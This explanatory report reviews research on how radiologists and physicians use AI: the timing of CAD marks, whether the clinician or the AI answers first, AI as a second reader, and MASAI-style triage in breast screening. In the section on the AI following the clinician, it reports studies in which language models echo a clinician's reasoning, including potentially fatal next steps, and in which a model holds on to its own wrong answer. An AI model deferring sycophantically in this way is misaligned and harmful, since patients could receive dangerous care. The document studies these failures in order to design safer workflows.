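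In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without simulated AI marks. When a mark correctly showed a nodule, the radiologists found it sooner but then searched more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer overall. Some of the extra time may have come from unfamiliarity, because all three read the X-rays with the marks first and without them at least two weeks later. The radiologists also differed greatly in how they handled false marks. On 12 healthy X-rays with a false mark, they answered 11, 10 and 2 correctly, compared with 12, 12 and 7, respectively, without the marks.

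These studies did not include a second-reader mode. Kunar (2022) compared the timing of marks directly in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. The 20 participants, most likely students, had no experience of reading mammograms. In each mode they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had added to the image. Of the 100 images with cancer, the software marked the cancer correctly on 60, marked the wrong place on 20 and put no mark on 20.

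Participants missed 29% of the cancers when the marks appeared at once and 21% when the marks appeared after a first answer. False alarms did not differ. The advantage of waiting came from images with a mark in the wrong place. Where the mark was correct, waiting increased the share of cancers missed from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people who have already answered "no cancer" tend to defend that answer and dismiss the mark.

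The better mode therefore depends on how often the software is right. If it had marked nearly all the cancers correctly, the participants would probably have done better with the marks visible from the start. The participants spent little more than a second on the first look and half a second on the second. Radiologists search more systematically, so it's unclear how far the finding applies to them.

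Second-reader mode also fails if people skip the second look. In another of Kunar's experiments, participants could choose to see the marks after answering, but did so on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared from the start, although they raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

Another worry is that people search less carefully when they know software will check their work. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers covered less of the image on the first look when marks were to follow than when they had no software. She argues that her own results count against this worry, since participants had fewer misses in second-reader mode than in concurrent mode. But she didn't compare second-reader mode with unaided reading, so her participants may still have searched less carefully than they would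 have done alone.

### Mammography software in practice

The US regulator, the FDA, first approved detection software for mammograms in 1998. According to Kunar, the FDA required radiologists to view the mammogram unaided before seeing the software's marks. Boone and colleagues report that in 2015 licences still most often required this order, known as second-reader mode. The FDA has since cleared some products for concurrent use, in which the marks appear during the first look, so buyers need to check which mode a product's label covers.

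Radiologists adopted the software quickly. Taylor, Monga and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* that US public health insurance paid for it by 2002, and that radiologists used it on 74% of American mammograms in 2008 and 92% in 2016. Kunar cites an estimate that the software cost more than $400 million a year.

Taylor, Monga and colleagues summarise two large American studies that found poor results. The first covered community clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists became less accurate overall when they used the software. The second, published in 2011, found that radiologists using the software recalled more healthy women without finding more cancers or finding them at an earlier stage. Both studies compared ordinary practice with and without the software, so differences between clinics may explain part of the result. Still,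 radiologists were already required to look unaided first, and that rule was not enough to make weak software useful.

One likely reason is that developers usually tested the software on collections with many cancers, while real screening has very few. Suppose 1,000 women attend, 6 have cancer, and the software marks all 6 cancers but also puts one false mark on each woman's mammogram. The radiologist then has to check 1,006 marks, of which only about 1 in 168 shows a cancer, and after a few weeks gets into the habit of dismissing them.

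Newer software has done better in concurrent mode. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, studied a screening programme in Córdoba, Spain. Two radiologists there read each scan, and the woman is recalled if either flags it. From March 2021, both saw an AI's marks as they read. The researchers compared 11,998 women screened in the year after this change with the same number screened in the year before it.

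Detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. With tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices, detection rose more, from 5.8 to 9.6 per 1,000, and recalls rose from 4.9% to 5.7%. For ordinary mammograms, the gain in detection could have been due to chance.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused all of this, particularly because the earlier year began in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic was disrupting screening. The programme also did not try second-reader mode, so its results do not show that concurrent marks are better than later ones. The results suggest that the quality of the software matters more than the timing. The AI gave its highest score to the correct spot in 101 of the 108 cancers that the programme found with its help, though this count excludes any cancers that both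 the AI and the radiologists missed.

### Conditions that favour each mode

Whether second-reader mode is worthwhile depends on how long the extra look takes and how much it finds. If experienced radiologists screened 1,000 people for polyps and 250 had them, figures from Boone and colleagues suggest that second-reader mode would identify about 6 more of those 250 than concurrent mode and raise about 5 fewer false alarms. If each reading took 2.9 minutes longer, as in the study by Taylor, Charman and colleagues, the extra work would total 48 hours, or about 8 hours for each additional patient found. This is a rough estimate that combines two studies, and the true difference in detection could be zero. More than half of the polyps in the larger study were 5 mm or smaller.

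Eight hours may be worth spending if the miss is serious. In the survey that Boone and colleagues used, patients and professionals together accepted 6 false alarms to find one more patient with polyps, but patients alone accepted 22. For cancers instead of polyps, the figure rose to 2,250. A service that misses cancers because its radiologists are tired or inexperienced has a good reason to spend time on the second look, but a service with a long backlog may not, because its waiting patients have not yet had a first look.

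The choice also depends on how long the unaided search takes. The radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study needed about 30 seconds per mammogram, so a short second look would add little time. An automated breast ultrasound examination, in which a machine scans the whole breast, typically produces more than 1,000 images. Searching them is most of the work, so marks that guide the search from the start could save the most time.

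Each false mark adds to the reading time in second-reader mode, and in concurrent mode it can distract the radiologist from a real abnormality before they have formed any opinion. Software with many false marks or many misses is therefore safer in second-reader mode, if it is worth using at all. Software that marks nearly every cancer and little else is better suited to concurrent mode, because the radiologist loses little by following it and is less likely to dismiss a correct mark.

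An organisation that chooses second-reader mode should have the system record the radiologist's unaided opinion and then show the marks automatically, because people often skip the marks when they can. The recorded opinions also let the organisation keep a running count of the mistakes that radiologists and the software share, which it cannot do in concurrent mode.

Colonography researchers have also tried a compromise, which *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography* describes. The radiologist checks the marks first, then quickly searches the unmarked bowel for larger growths that the software missed. Boone and colleagues cite work that found this as effective as second-reader mode and faster. Making the search of unmarked areas a separate step addresses the main weakness of concurrent mode, but the design still depends on radiologists doing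 that step properly when they are busy.

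## Deciding whether the clinician reasons before or after seeing the AI's opinion

Some software only marks an image and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. Other software gives its own opinion, such as a list of likely diagnoses, a probability of cancer or a recommended next test. The clinician can see this opinion before forming their own (the AI-first order) or only after committing to one (the clinician-first order). In both orders, the AI's opinion does not affect how much reading a case gets, which distinguishes them from AI-first triage.

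Clinicians can anchor on whichever opinion comes first, the AI's or their own. A clinician who sees the AI's diagnosis first may stay too close to it, while one who has already written down an answer may defend it against good advice. The few experiments that compare the two orders suggest that the AI's opinion usually has more influence when it comes first. This added influence helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong, so the choice of order depends largely on how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician.

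### A trial with 70 physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning before and after seeing the AI's opinion among 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. In one-hour online sessions, the physicians worked through up to six written cases taken from real patients, each with a history, examination findings and laboratory results. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. Four points were for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions.

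The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and could use its analysis from the start. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered with the help of ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted in both the case and their answers. After reading the AI's analysis, they had to either revise their answers or keep them. The system could also compare the physician's analysis with its own and criticise each diagnosis. The clinician-first group saw this comparison automatically, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it, so the groups differed in slightly more than the order.

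| Answers graded | Cases | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician-first group, before seeing the AI's analysis | 146 | 75% | – |
| Clinician-first group, final answers | 146 | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI-first group | 108 | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% | – |

The 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first group's own first answers, because no group worked without AI throughout. The gain from 75% to 82% is therefore a before-and-after difference in the same physicians on the same cases, and some of it may come from looking at the case again. The gap between 75% and 85% is between two randomly assigned groups, but the physicians behind the 75% knew they could revise their answers later and may have tried less hard. Physicians in an earlier trial who worked on the same cases without AI had a median score of 74%, which is some reassurance that the baseline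 is not too low.

The AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the clinician-first group, with a margin of error from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so the result does not show that the two orders are equally good. The AI-first group did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on clinically actionable decisions, which matter most to a patient. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, partly because this was one of several secondary comparisons. The test also treated every case as independent although each physician handled about four, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

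Seeing the AI's opinion second also improved actionable decisions. Scores rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%), by a single point in all but one. The researchers could count these losses only because the physicians had recorded their first answers. The AI may have worsened as many decisions or more in the AI-first group, but nobody knows what those physicians would have decided without it.

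Neither group did better than the AI alone. The AI's 87% is an average over 30 analyses, five for each case (the paper's abstract gives 90%, close to the median of 89.5%). The differences between the AI and the two groups could be due to chance. The written cases also favoured the AI, because someone had already gathered the relevant facts. In a clinic, the physician has to decide what to ask, examine and test before there is a case to give the AI.

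### When the AI follows the clinician

The AI can also anchor on the physician's opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but in the clinician-first group the AI received the case and the answers together. A language model generates text from everything in its input, so the answers could still influence its analysis despite the instruction.

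The researchers checked 29 cases from each group, all from two of the six vignettes. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had received only the case, its list contained all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers and in 24% when it had not.

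Such agreement adds no new evidence, but the physician may still take it as confirmation and become more confident.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how seeing a clinician's reasoning affects the AI's accuracy. They tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed each case without, and then with, a simulated clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list it. GPT-4o's figure fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. Reasoning that included the correct diagnosis raised the average by 20.4 points, though the models may have copied some of those correct answers.

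The models also repeated dangerous advice. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the next steps that independent clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, in its high-reasoning configuration, repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy in the three models they tested this way. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%.

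A more direct solution is to hide the clinician's opinion from the AI, as follows.

1. The software sends the case alone to the AI and stores the analysis.
2. The clinician records an answer without seeing that analysis.
3. The software shows the clinician the stored analysis.
4. If the organisation wants a comparison of the two opinions, the software asks for it in a separate request and keeps the original analysis unchanged.

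If the AI analyzes the case without seeing the clinician's answer, the answer cannot influence its analysis. This need not cause any delay, because the AI can run while the clinician is thinking. The software should withhold the answer automatically, since users do not always follow instructions. Six of the 43 physicians in Everett's clinician-first group departed from the procedure, for example by pasting in only the case, which would have accidentally given them an analysis that their own answer had not influenced.

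The AI still needs the clinician's observations, such as a rash seen during an examination, but it should not receive the clinician's opinion that an allergy caused the rash until it has finished its own assessment. Observations and opinions are hard to separate in ordinary records. A referral note that mentions "suspected pneumonia", for example, contains both.

When the AI compares the two opinions in the last step, it may favor its own. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes a test in which a model chose between its own earlier answer, which was wrong, and a physician's correct one. The model kept its own answer in about 70% of trials, whichever answer was listed first. Hiding the clinician's input therefore makes the AI's first analysis independent, but it does not prevent bias in the later comparison.

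### What happened when radiologists went first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings on each as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's assessment and could change their answers afterwards.

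The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle appeared when the score reached 60%. Radiologists in the AI-first group marked 71% of these flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the clinician-first group. The triangle itself seems to have influenced the radiologists. In the AI-first group, the share marked present rose from 20% for findings that scored just under 60% to 48% for those just over. In the clinician-first group, it rose only from 25% to 40%. For findings that needed urgent care, the two groups responded to flags almost identically, perhaps because the radiologists examined those findings more carefully themselves.

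Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's opinion rarely changed their answers afterward, revising 70 of 10,560. When they disagreed with the AI, they revised about 5% of their answers. For this group, having the AI's opinion was little different from having no AI.

Overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group, 90% in the clinician-first group and 94% for the AI alone. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues learned more by separating cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, using the findings that radiologists dispute least.

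| | AI-first accuracy | Clinician-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The AI-first order gained 2 points when the AI was right and lost 4 when it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally harmful, that order is better as long as the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide because there were so few radiologists. A service that considers the AI's typical mistakes especially dangerous should require a much more accurate AI.

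*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) found a larger advantage for showing the AI's opinion first. Three radiologists judged 500 breast ultrasound cases unaided, then again after seeing the AI's risk assessment. After a four-week break, they judged 450 of the cases with the assessment visible from the start. On an accuracy score where 0.5 is guessing, they averaged 0.75 unaided, 0.78 when they saw the assessment after answering, and 0.82 when they saw it first. All three did best when they saw it first, but none matched the AI's own 0.86.

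Some of that advantage may come from practice, because every radiologist used the AI-first order last and on familiar cases. The researchers included staff of Koios Medical, which develops this kind of software.

Barinov and colleagues suggest why order might matter more when the AI gives a diagnosis than when it marks suspicious spots. A radiologist searching an image can add the software's marks to their own list without giving anything up. But a diagnosis is a single verdict, so a radiologist who has already given one must abandon it to follow an AI that disagrees.

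Radiologists sometimes abandon their answers, even correct ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI's output. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the standard scale of suspicion.

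When the altered recommendation came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came after their own first impression, they gave up a correct impression to follow it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The small difference could easily be due to chance. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the first may include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, while the second counts only correct answers they gave up. Still, the result shows that answering first does not reliably protect radiologists from bad advice.

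Heatmaps cut the rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. The radiologists may also have improved at spotting bad recommendations with practice, since they used the heatmaps in the last of the three rounds. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use should be, so the study does not show how often such errors occur in real screening.

Pesapane's radiologists changed their answers much more readily than Fogliato's did, possibly because they gave one overall rating, which they could move by a single category, while Fogliato's had to reopen individual answers in a list of 33. The AI's perceived expertise may also matter. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior endocrinologists diagnosed difficult cases and then reviewed the output of PULSE, a diagnostic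 AI that searches the scientific literature. PULSE's main diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. When the physicians' first diagnosis was wrong and PULSE disagreed with it, they corrected themselves in 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician. They also sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion from PULSE.

### Making the first answer count

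An organisation that wants clinicians to answer first should have them commit to what they would do next as well as a diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) received wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct category of suspicion, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3%. A form that records only the category would therefore miss the more common error.

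Working out an answer may protect people from misleading AI advice more than the order itself does. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers, in which half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. Those who judged each classroom scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to be misled than those who saw it first. They also had to produce their own response and go through a review stage, so the benefit can't be attributed to the order alone. A clinician who clicks "normal" just to reveal the AI's opinion would probably benefit much less.

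As in second-reader mode, the software should save the clinician's first answer. If it also locks that answer and records the final one separately, the organisation can count how often the AI's opinion corrected a clinician's error and how often it introduced one. The record may also matter after a mistake. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) mentions research suggesting that jurors' views of responsibility depend partly on whether a radiologist reviewed the images once or twice.

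### Choosing an order

If accuracy is the main aim and the AI is clearly better than the clinicians at the task, the AI-first order is better. Barinov's results and the actionable decisions in Everett's trial both give some support for this, though neither is strong evidence. But in both studies the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so an organisation should also consider letting the AI decide some cases without them. If the clinicians are at least as accurate as the AI, having them answer first protects what they know, provided they take disagreements seriously afterwards.

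The clinician's and the AI's judgements are independent only if the clinician answers before seeing the AI's opinion and the AI has not seen the clinician's answer. Otherwise, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. An organisation that prefers to show the AI's opinion first in daily work can still have clinicians answer first on a random sample of cases, to keep measuring which mistakes the two share.

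Speed is a fairly weak reason to choose one order over the other. Both of Fogliato's groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. In Everett's trial, the AI-first group was 57 seconds faster per case, a difference that could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded the six physicians who had not followed the procedure. At that rate, a physician with 30 such cases a day would save 46 minutes. But these were difficult written cases that took more than ten minutes each, and routine cases would leave less time to save.

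For training, it is safer for clinicians to reason before seeing the AI's opinion, because inexperienced readers are the most likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

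A recorded first answer also gives a supervisor something to discuss with a trainee. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed the category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. A supervisor can ask a trainee to point to the finding that justified the change, and a trainee who can't has probably deferred to the AI.

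## Using AI as one of two independent readers

An AI that reads scans independently can take the second radiologist's place or join two radiologists as an extra reader. In both designs, a scan that only the AI flags usually goes to arbitration, so the arbitrators determine how many of the AI's extra detections and false alarms lead to a recall.

### One scan under each design

Suppose a mammogram shows a faint shadow that the AI flags but radiologists tend to pass over.

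- Under ordinary double reading, two radiologists call the scan normal and the woman hears that all is well. This takes two readings.
- If the AI has replaced the second radiologist, one radiologist calls the scan normal and the AI flags it. Arbitrators look at the AI's marks and any earlier mammograms, then decide. This takes one reading and an arbitration.
- If the AI is an extra reader, two radiologists call the scan normal, the AI flags it, and senior readers look again. This takes two readings and a review.

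Replacing the second radiologist with AI saves one reading per scan, but each additional arbitration reduces the saving. Studies often assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. On that assumption, the replacement saves time unless 20 or more extra scans per 100 go to arbitration.

The work may also move to different staff. In Britain, some readers are radiographers with extra training. If a service relies on them for second readings and on senior radiologists for arbitration, using AI will free up radiographers' time but require more time from radiologists.

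### Four combinations tested on the same women

The ScreenTrustCAD trial compared these designs at one Stockholm hospital. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women who attended screening between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI from the South Korean company Lunit judged every scan separately. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's score and marks in view and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every scan had three separate verdicts, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have caught.

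| Readers | First-stage readings by radiologists | Scans sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 111,162 | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 55,581 | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 111,162 | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| The AI alone | 0 | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

If the AI had replaced the second radiologist, the hospital would have found 11 more cancers, a gain of 4% (margin of error 0% to 9%), and recalled 73 fewer women. It would have halved the first-stage readings but held 868 more consensus discussions. If a discussion takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time would have fallen by about 39%.

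The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged, but dropping the second radiologist would have lost 8 that only that radiologist flagged, for a net gain of 11. Keeping both radiologists and adding the AI would have found all 269 cancers, but with 46% more consensus discussions than ordinary double reading.

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. However, two radiologists had also read all of these scans, and the panel knew which ones the radiologists had flagged. A panel that saw only the AI's flags might have decided differently.

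The trial could not count cancers that all three readers missed. Unlike the randomised MASAI trial, it also could not compare interval cancers between arrangements, because every woman went through all of them at once. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, and one of the researchers has received speaker fees from the company.

### How the Stockholm panel treated the AI's flags

Subtracting one row of the table from another also shows what happened to scans according to who flagged them.

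| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 | 29% |
| Only one or both radiologists | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 | 3% |
| Only the AI | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 | 22% |

The panel was six times as likely to recall a woman when only radiologists had flagged her scan as when only the AI had. But the women it recalled when only the AI had flagged their scans were far more likely to have cancer. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, also found that cancer was more common among recalled women whose scans were flagged by the AI rather than a radiologist.

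The researchers suspect that panel members were inclined to dismiss a scan because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing wrong with it. The numbers fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the scans the AI flagged may have included a few obvious cancers and very few others, in which case the panel was right to dismiss the rest. To find out, researchers would need to follow the 1,811 women whom the panel did not recall.

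If the suspicion is correct, it also affects the trial's main result. In a hospital where the AI really has replaced the second radiologist, the panel will know that only one colleague passed the scan. It will probably dismiss fewer of the AI's flags, so the hospital could find more cancers and recall more people than in the trial.

### Extra readers in Hungary and Scotland

Some services have used AI as an extra reader in live screening. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a Hungarian study in which AI flagged scans that two readers had cleared. Cancer detection rose by 5% to 13%, and recalls rose modestly.

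De Vries and colleagues used the AI in the same way for 10,889 women in the live part of their Scottish study. Routine double reading found 106 cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 of the scans that routine reading had passed, and two or three senior readers reviewed each one. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers, 7 of them invasive. Detection rose by 10.4% and recalls by 11.3%. The extra reviews would increase human readings by 6% if one person did each review, or about 12% if two did.

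The Scottish reviewers dismissed the AI's flags about as often as the Stockholm panel did. They recalled 4% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, even though they had been told to recall women for subtle signs. Of those recalled, 20% had cancer. In 54% of the dismissed cases, the reviewers saw no notable change since the woman's previous mammogram, which the AI had not used. In another 37%, the AI had marked calcium in blood vessels or features that looked benign.

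A service can reduce this work by raising the cut-off. At the next stricter setting, the AI would have flagged 896 scans instead of 1,345 and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

The study also showed a practical risk of relying on AI as a reader. An IT fault kept the scans of 4,992 other women from reaching the AI. This did not disrupt their screening, because two people were reading every scan anyway. A service that has replaced its second radiologist needs people ready to read scans when the AI can't receive them or when they fall outside its approved use, such as those of women with breast implants. The AI excluded about 10% of scans in Scotland.

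### What arbitration did in London

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested the replacement design with old scans from 45,602 women at two London centres. The researchers kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with one from an AI made by Google, where several of them work. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the scans as they would in a clinic. The same readers also arbitrated the cases from the original double reading, to make the comparison fair.

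The increase in arbitration depended on each centre's rules. The first centre arbitrates only when its readers disagree, and there the AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The second arbitrates every scan that either reader flags, so it already had many more arbitrations, and the number rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125.

Warren and colleagues estimate a saving in reading time of 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming that arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. These percentages appear to leave the existing arbitration out of the original workload. Including it reduces the savings to 33% and 34%. Both fall to about 31% when the women whose scans the AI could not process are also counted, because they would still need two human readers.

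*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, covers five British services. In four of them, the two readers did not work blind to each other's opinions. Readers who can see a colleague's answer probably disagree less often, so an AI that judges independently could create more disputes than the person it replaces. According to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, the project also ran the AI in live clinics, without letting it affect care, to find out how hard it would be to install.

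After arbitration, the two arrangements performed almost equally well. With the AI, the recall rate was 3.9% and sensitivity was 49.2%, compared with 4.2% and 48.0% without it. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer found in the 39 months after the screen, including many that no reader could have been expected to see.

Before arbitration, the AI seemed to offer much earlier detection. Among the 136 women whose cancers appeared between screens, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32%, compared with 15% for two human readers. Arbitrators dismissed most of these early warnings, which reduced the figures to 9% and 6%. The results were similar for cancers found at the next screen.

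In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Some of these decisions were reasonable on the evidence shown. The researchers could check the AI's marks for 84 of the women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36, only the right place in 24, and both the right place and at least one wrong one in 20. In those 20, the arbitrators had to pick out the real cancer from the false marks. The other 4 women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one but not the other.

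Recalling every woman the AI flagged would not have been a good alternative. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who did not, or about 25 women without cancer for each one with it. Recalling them all would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9.2%, and some of the 93 cancers might still have been too small to find.

Simulations that leave out arbitration can therefore make the AI look too good. In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024) modelled replacing one of the two radiologists in a Turkish programme with an AI. Radiologists' readings fell by half and the number of cancers found rose from 68 to 84. But the model included no arbitration, and the 16 extra cancers were ones that the programme had originally missed or that appeared between screens. The London arbitrators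 dismissed most of the AI's warnings about such cancers.

### Making arbitration work better

Warren and colleagues suggest several changes to the software, including letting the AI compare a scan with earlier ones, reducing false marks and showing the AI's confidence in each mark. Scans the AI rates as very suspicious could also go straight to recall. This would keep some detections from being overruled, but the AI alone would decide those recalls. More than half of the arbitrators who answered a survey thought the AI was unreliable when earlier mammograms were available, so letting it use those images might make them more willing to act on its flags.

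A service could also hide from the panel whether the AI or a radiologist flagged a scan, so that the panel could not dismiss a flag merely because it came from the AI. Marks from the AI and from radiologists would then have to look the same, and the panel would lose the AI's score, which is useful information. None of these studies tested this design.

A service should record AI-only and radiologist-only flags separately, along with the number of recalls and cancers that follow from each. If AI-only flags lead to few recalls but many of the people recalled have cancer, as in Stockholm, the service has good reason to re-examine a sample of the dismissed scans.

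### Countries where one radiologist reads each scan

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for the AI to replace. Using AI as an independent second reader would add work, because the practice would still pay a radiologist to read every mammogram and would also need someone to settle disagreements.

AI might find more missed cancers in the United States than in Europe, because only one person there has read each scan. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*, Hofvind, the head of Norway's screening programme, and the American radiologist Christoph Lee argue that American patients would probably benefit from having more people read each scan. But the Swedish, Scottish and London studies compared the AI arrangements with double reading and arbitration, so they do not show how much an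 AI would add to a single radiologist.

Arbitration also kept recalls down in these studies. In Stockholm, the first radiologist or the AI flagged 8.9% of women, and the panel reduced this to a recall rate of 2.8%. Recalling every flagged woman would have more than tripled recalls. This comparison is uncertain, because radiologists may flag more scans when they know a panel will check their flags than when their decision is final.

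A European programme can pay for the AI partly with the money saved on readings, but an American radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) says that US practices receive no reimbursement for the cost of AI. He or she also says that patients and doctors are not ready to accept AI readings without a radiologist's oversight. A practice with one reader per scan could save readings only by letting the AI read some scans alone, and no radiologist would see those scans unless the AI flagged them.

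## Letting AI decide how many people read a case, and how soon

In AI-first triage, at least one person still reads every scan, but the AI's score determines how many people read it or how soon.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-first triage. In the triage group, only scans with the AI's top score of 10 had two readers, and radiologists saw the AI's marks on scans that scored 8 or more. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. The table combines these results with counts the trial's team reported earlier.

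| | AI-first triage | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Triage cut the number of readings by 44%. It led to 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers found, so the number of false alarms barely changed (772 with triage, 765 without).

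Because most scans no longer had a second reader, the trial mainly checked whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20%. The rate in the triage group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so triage passed. But the range also includes 1, so the trial does not show that triage reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases". The triage group did have 11 fewer, but chance could easily explain that difference. It also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). The researchers present these differences as descriptive, not as tested results.

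The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers detected at screening. Sensitivity was calculated as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 for triage and 262 of 355 for double reading. If the triage group had had 93 interval cancers, as the double-reading group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

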